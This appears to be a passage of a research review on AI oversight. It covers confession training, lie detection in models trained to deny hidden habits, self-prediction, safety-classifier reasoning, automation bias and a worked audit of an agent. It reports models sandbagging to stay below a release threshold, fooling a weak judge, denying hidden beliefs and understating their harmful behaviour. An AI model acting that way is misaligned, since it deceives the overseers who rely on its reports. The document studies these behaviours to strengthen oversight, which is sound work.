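In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it confessed. The model admitted about 91% of its failures if it misbehaved in half of the cases, but only 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

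OpenAI also trained a model against a weak judge. As training went on, the model's answers fooled the judge more often, but its reports grew more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, suggest that an admission is easier to write than a convincing lie, and easier for a judge to verify.

They also compared reports from before and after a later round of training. Another model sorted the reports by whether they admitted that the misbehavior broke an instruction, mentioned the misbehavior without saying it broke one, expressed uncertainty about it, left it out or denied it. Where the model had misbehaved, the main change was from uncertainty to a clear admission. A yes/no question would have hidden this change by forcing the model to choose an answer even when it was uncertain.

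On a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), the trained model seemed to get worse. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay below a score that would prevent its release. Whether that counts as a confession depends on what the judge has to look for.

Training may have made the reports more thorough rather than more honest, since either would raise these scores. The experiments also didn't include a plain yes/no question to the same model about the same conduct, so the advantage of the open report is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a report makes separate claims that someone can check. Barak and colleagues warn that, because the report has a fixed structure, a model may answer honestly about the things developers ask about and leave out problems that nobody thought to include.

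Direct questions fail when training has taught a model to deny something. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to have hidden habits and to deny them when asked. One model assumed that its user was a woman, and revealed this by using feminine forms when it translated a sentence about going to the bakery into French. But when the user asked whether it knew their gender, it replied that it had no information, even though it had just written in its reasoning that the user was female.

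A judge that read the models' reasoning detected such lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The score is this high partly because Cooney and colleagues chose models that stated their hidden beliefs in their reasoning. Of the methods that didn't read the reasoning, the best scored 0.65 and the other two about 0.5. All of them had done much better on models prompted to lie.

Overseers may also want to know what a model *would* do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as dropping a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the replies with the models' measured behavior in nine tests. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

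| Question | Correlation |
|---|---|
| How often would you do this? | 0.04 |
| How often would capable AI agents in general do this? | 0.16 |
| In which of two situations would you do this more? | 0.22 |
| How often would you do this, given the exact test items? | 0.24 |
| The same, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |

Forced choice helped here, and Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model comparing two situations doesn't have to state an incriminating rate about itself. When asked for rates directly, the models understated harmful behavior, and asking about AI agents in general removed most of the understatement. The models seem to know something about how AI systems behave, but little about themselves. These questions concerned predictions, however, so the low correlations don't show that a model would misreport an action it had just taken and could still read in its context window.

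### Asking whether something is acceptable

A safety classifier is a model that labels messages or actions as safe or unsafe, so that other software can block unsafe ones. Many recent classifiers write their reasoning before the label. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) tested whether this helps by training two versions of a small Llama model on the same 127,465 conversations, one to reason before labeling and the other to give only the label. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were correct, were 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without.

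When Na had a classifier write its reasoning again, the verdict changed on about 5% of items. This stability could mean that the model had settled on the verdict beforehand, as Na believes, or that it reasoned soundly about the same message each time. Stronger evidence for Na's interpretation comes from a probe on the model's activations, which gave about the same confidence near the start of the reasoning as at the verdict.

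In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning raised accuracy but could make a model miss more unsafe texts when false alarms had to be rare. A filter that reads millions of harmless messages must rarely block one, so they set the threshold to flag at most 1% of safe texts. At that threshold, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it labeled them immediately and 13.8% when it reasoned first.

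The likely cause is that reasoning concentrates a model's scores on fewer values, as Wang and colleagues found with graders. Most of the reasoning-first scores were close to 0 or 1, so mistakes received scores as extreme as correct verdicts did, and no threshold could separate them. In one case, the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Chegini and colleagues found the same rise on average across false alarms, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every false alarm ends with a high score by definition. The drop in recall doesn't depend on selecting false alarms.

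The two studies' accuracy results differ, perhaps because Na trained a separate model for each format. Chegini and colleagues switched reasoning off during testing, even in a model trained on examples with reasoning, which may have put the immediate labels at a disadvantage. Reasoning sometimes helped at the strict threshold. On one set of questions about COVID-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B detected 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging its two scores raised this to 79.2%, so developers who can run both formats have good reason to do so.

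Neither format tells a classifier what to do when it is unsure. Suppose that letting a harmful action through costs 20 units, blocking a harmless one costs 1, and having a person review it costs 0.5. If the action is harmful with probability $q$, the expected costs are

$$\text{allow}=20q,\qquad \text{block}=1-q,\qquad \text{refer}=0.5$$

If the reviewer is always right, referral has the lowest expected loss when $q$ is between 0.025 and 0.5. But a classifier that gives a harmless message a score of 0.99 will never refer it. Reasoning-first classifiers would therefore probably refer fewer of their own mistakes than classifiers that label immediately.

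This is an inference from the spread of the scores, because the classifiers in these experiments had to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and could not refer a message to a person. In the closest test, Chegini and colleagues told the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were, say, 90% certain. With reasoning on, this raised QwQ-32B's recall on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1% at the strict threshold. But that instruction has the model label doubtful messages safe, whereas a referral would send them to a person. Xu's results suggest that adding "refer to a person" to the list of answers won't be enough, because the fact-checking graders often ignored the "conflicting" option until the prompt explained when to use it.

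A well-balanced format does not help if overseers ask the wrong question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied models' explanations of why a system of rules had denied a request. In one case, a family applied for public housing, and the model explained that their assets were over the limit. This was true, but they also owned a suitable home, which was a separate ground for denial, so they would be denied again if they reduced their assets and reapplied. Model judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether its reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, a strong judge could identify the ones that failed.

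### What human reviewers notice

People who review a model's verdict often see its reasoning as well. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice when that reasoning is faulty. They showed 800 people one moral scenario each, with an image, a model's verdict and its reasoning. They left some of the reasoning intact and put a single kind of error into the rest.

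| Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Important step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People's trust in the model correlated strongly with whether they agreed with its verdict (0.82) and less strongly with whether they reported an error (−0.45). The first correlation is partly due to the wording of the trust question, which asked whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. The errors reduced trust by up to one point. The missing steps are the main concern for oversight, because people noticed them in fewer than half of cases, and 15.5% of people reported an error even when there was none.

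A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but did not change their trust. The estimated effect would lower a 60% detection rate to about 48%. Everyone answered the question about errors before the questions about agreement and trust. Reviewers might find fewer errors if nobody asked them to look, but this experiment can't show that.

AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

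In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult one. In the last experiment, where the AI's advice appeared automatically, they declined 35% without AI and 1% with it. Across the experiments that offered no payment for accuracy, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for those without. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

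Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the fourth experiment, these incentives raised the share of questions they declined, but only from 2% to 8% when AI was available. With the incentives and AI, participants got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question.

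Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible, because its advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and following advice from a system that is usually right would be reasonable. The experiments show that people stop declining to answer once an answer is available, but not how often this would happen with a reliable adviser, or with reviewers who check a verdict instead of answering trivia.

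When people had to rate their confidence after each answer, those without AI declined only 17% of the questions, compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments. The researchers suspect that asking for a rating encouraged guessing, which would matter to anyone designing a review form. However, the samples were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, also depends on who is reviewing and how much work a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A form that lets reviewers accept the AI's verdict with one click but requires a paragraph to reject it therefore favors acceptance. Results from paid online participants may exaggerate the problem. In the *Survey for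 Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four didn't, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work.

### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Answering first may help a human reviewer even where it hurts a model, because a reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the AI's judgment can't have copied it.

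In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants classified aircraft in ten scenarios, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. This design measures how far advice moves an answer already recorded. It can't show whether recording an answer first makes people less swayed by advice, because everyone who received advice had already answered. To test that, researchers would have to assign some participants at random to see the advice before judging.

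Such a test could count how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) discusses this measure of automation bias in connection with pathology. The test should also count how often good advice corrects a wrong first judgment. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who had stated a position put more effort into defending it, so committing first might make reviewers resist good advice as well as bad.

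Recording a first judgment is useful even if it has no psychological effect. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, there are two possible verdicts, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on

$$0.8\times 0.1+0.2\times 0.9=0.26$$

of cases and will both be wrong on 2%. A second look at the disagreements could therefore catch eight of the AI's ten errors in every 100 cases. If the reviewer simply accepts the AI's verdicts, all ten errors remain and nothing marks them. The benefit is smaller if the reviewer and the AI tend to fail on the same hard cases.

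### A worked audit

Suppose a company wants to know how often its AI agent goes beyond what users asked for. It has a model read the agent's logs and answer the question "Did this action stay within the user's instructions?" The numbers in this example are invented.

The team first decides what the answer is for. It will restrict the agent if more than 20% of its actions went beyond the instructions. To estimate a percentage to within 5 points in the worst case, it needs

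$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 385$$

actions, which it rounds up to 400, drawn at random. That is enough for a common fault but not for a rare one. If the agent deleted files without permission once in 1,000 actions, a sample of 400 would contain no example about two thirds of the time.

The team then words the question in two ways, asking either whether the action stayed within the instructions or whether it went beyond them, so that "yes" and "no" swap meanings. Each wording has an answer-first version and a reasoning-first version, which makes four versions in total. All four offer "unclear" as an option and explain that it applies when the log or the instructions aren't enough to decide. The team lists "yes" first for half of the actions and "no" first for the other half. It runs each version twice on every action, for a total of 3,200 calls, and checks the token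 counts to confirm that the answer-first versions involve no hidden reasoning.

It also fixes two rules before looking at any results:

- The format has decided the overall result if two equivalent versions fall on opposite sides of 20% and the gap between them is larger than reruns produce.
- Individual verdicts are unusable in a given order if swapping the wording changes over 5 points more of them than a rerun does.

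The table gives the results of the first run. The last column is the noise floor, from comparing the two runs.

| Wording | Order | Within | Beyond | Unclear | Changed on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stay within" | answer-first | 64% | 26% | 10% | 6% |
| "go beyond" | answer-first | 80% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| "stay within" | reasoning-first | 71% | 16% | 13% | 8% |
| "go beyond" | reasoning-first | 73% | 14% | 13% | 8% |

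A team that used only the first version would have gotten a 95% interval of 22% to 30% and restricted the agent, while a team that used only the second would have gotten 7% to 13% and left the agent alone. More data would have made each team more confident in its answer.

To compare the two wordings, the team counts how many actions moved into "beyond" ($b=68$) and how many moved out of it ($c=4$) between "go beyond" and "stay within". The difference and its standard error are

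$$\frac{b-c}{n}=0.16,\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx 0.020$$

The answer-first format fails both rules. The gap is 16 points, with an interval of about 12 to 20, while reruns moved the share by at most one point. Swapping the wording also changed 20% of the individual verdicts, compared with a noise floor of 5% to 6%.

Both reasoning-first versions pass. They fall below 20%, and swapping the wording changed 9% of verdicts, only a point above the noise floor. With the "stay within" wording, reasoning first lowered the share of violations from 26% to 16%, and someone who had tested only that wording might have concluded that reasoning made the model more lenient. With the other wording, the share rose from 10% to 14%. Averaged over both wordings, the model judged 72% of actions "within" in either order, so reasoning mainly reduced a tendency to answer "no".

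The team can't stop there, because the unclear cases could still change the decision. If all of them were violations, the total would be well above 20%. The two reasoning-first versions agreed on "within" for 274 actions and on "beyond" for 44. For the other 82, they either disagreed or both answered "unclear", and the team sends these to human reviewers. The team mixes in 100 of the 274 actions that both versions judged "within", and the reviewers record their own judgments before seeing the model's.

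The reviewers find 12 violations among the 82, which brings the total to 56 out of 400, or 14%, with an interval of about 11% to 17%. They find none among the 100 agreed "within" verdicts, so the error rate for such verdicts is probably under 3%. An error rate of 3% would add about eight violations, or two percentage points, and the estimate would still be below 20%.

If the reviewers had found many violations among those 100 actions, the model's verdicts would have been unreliable even though they passed both rules. All four versions could share the same mistake, such as treating anything the user didn't forbid as permitted.
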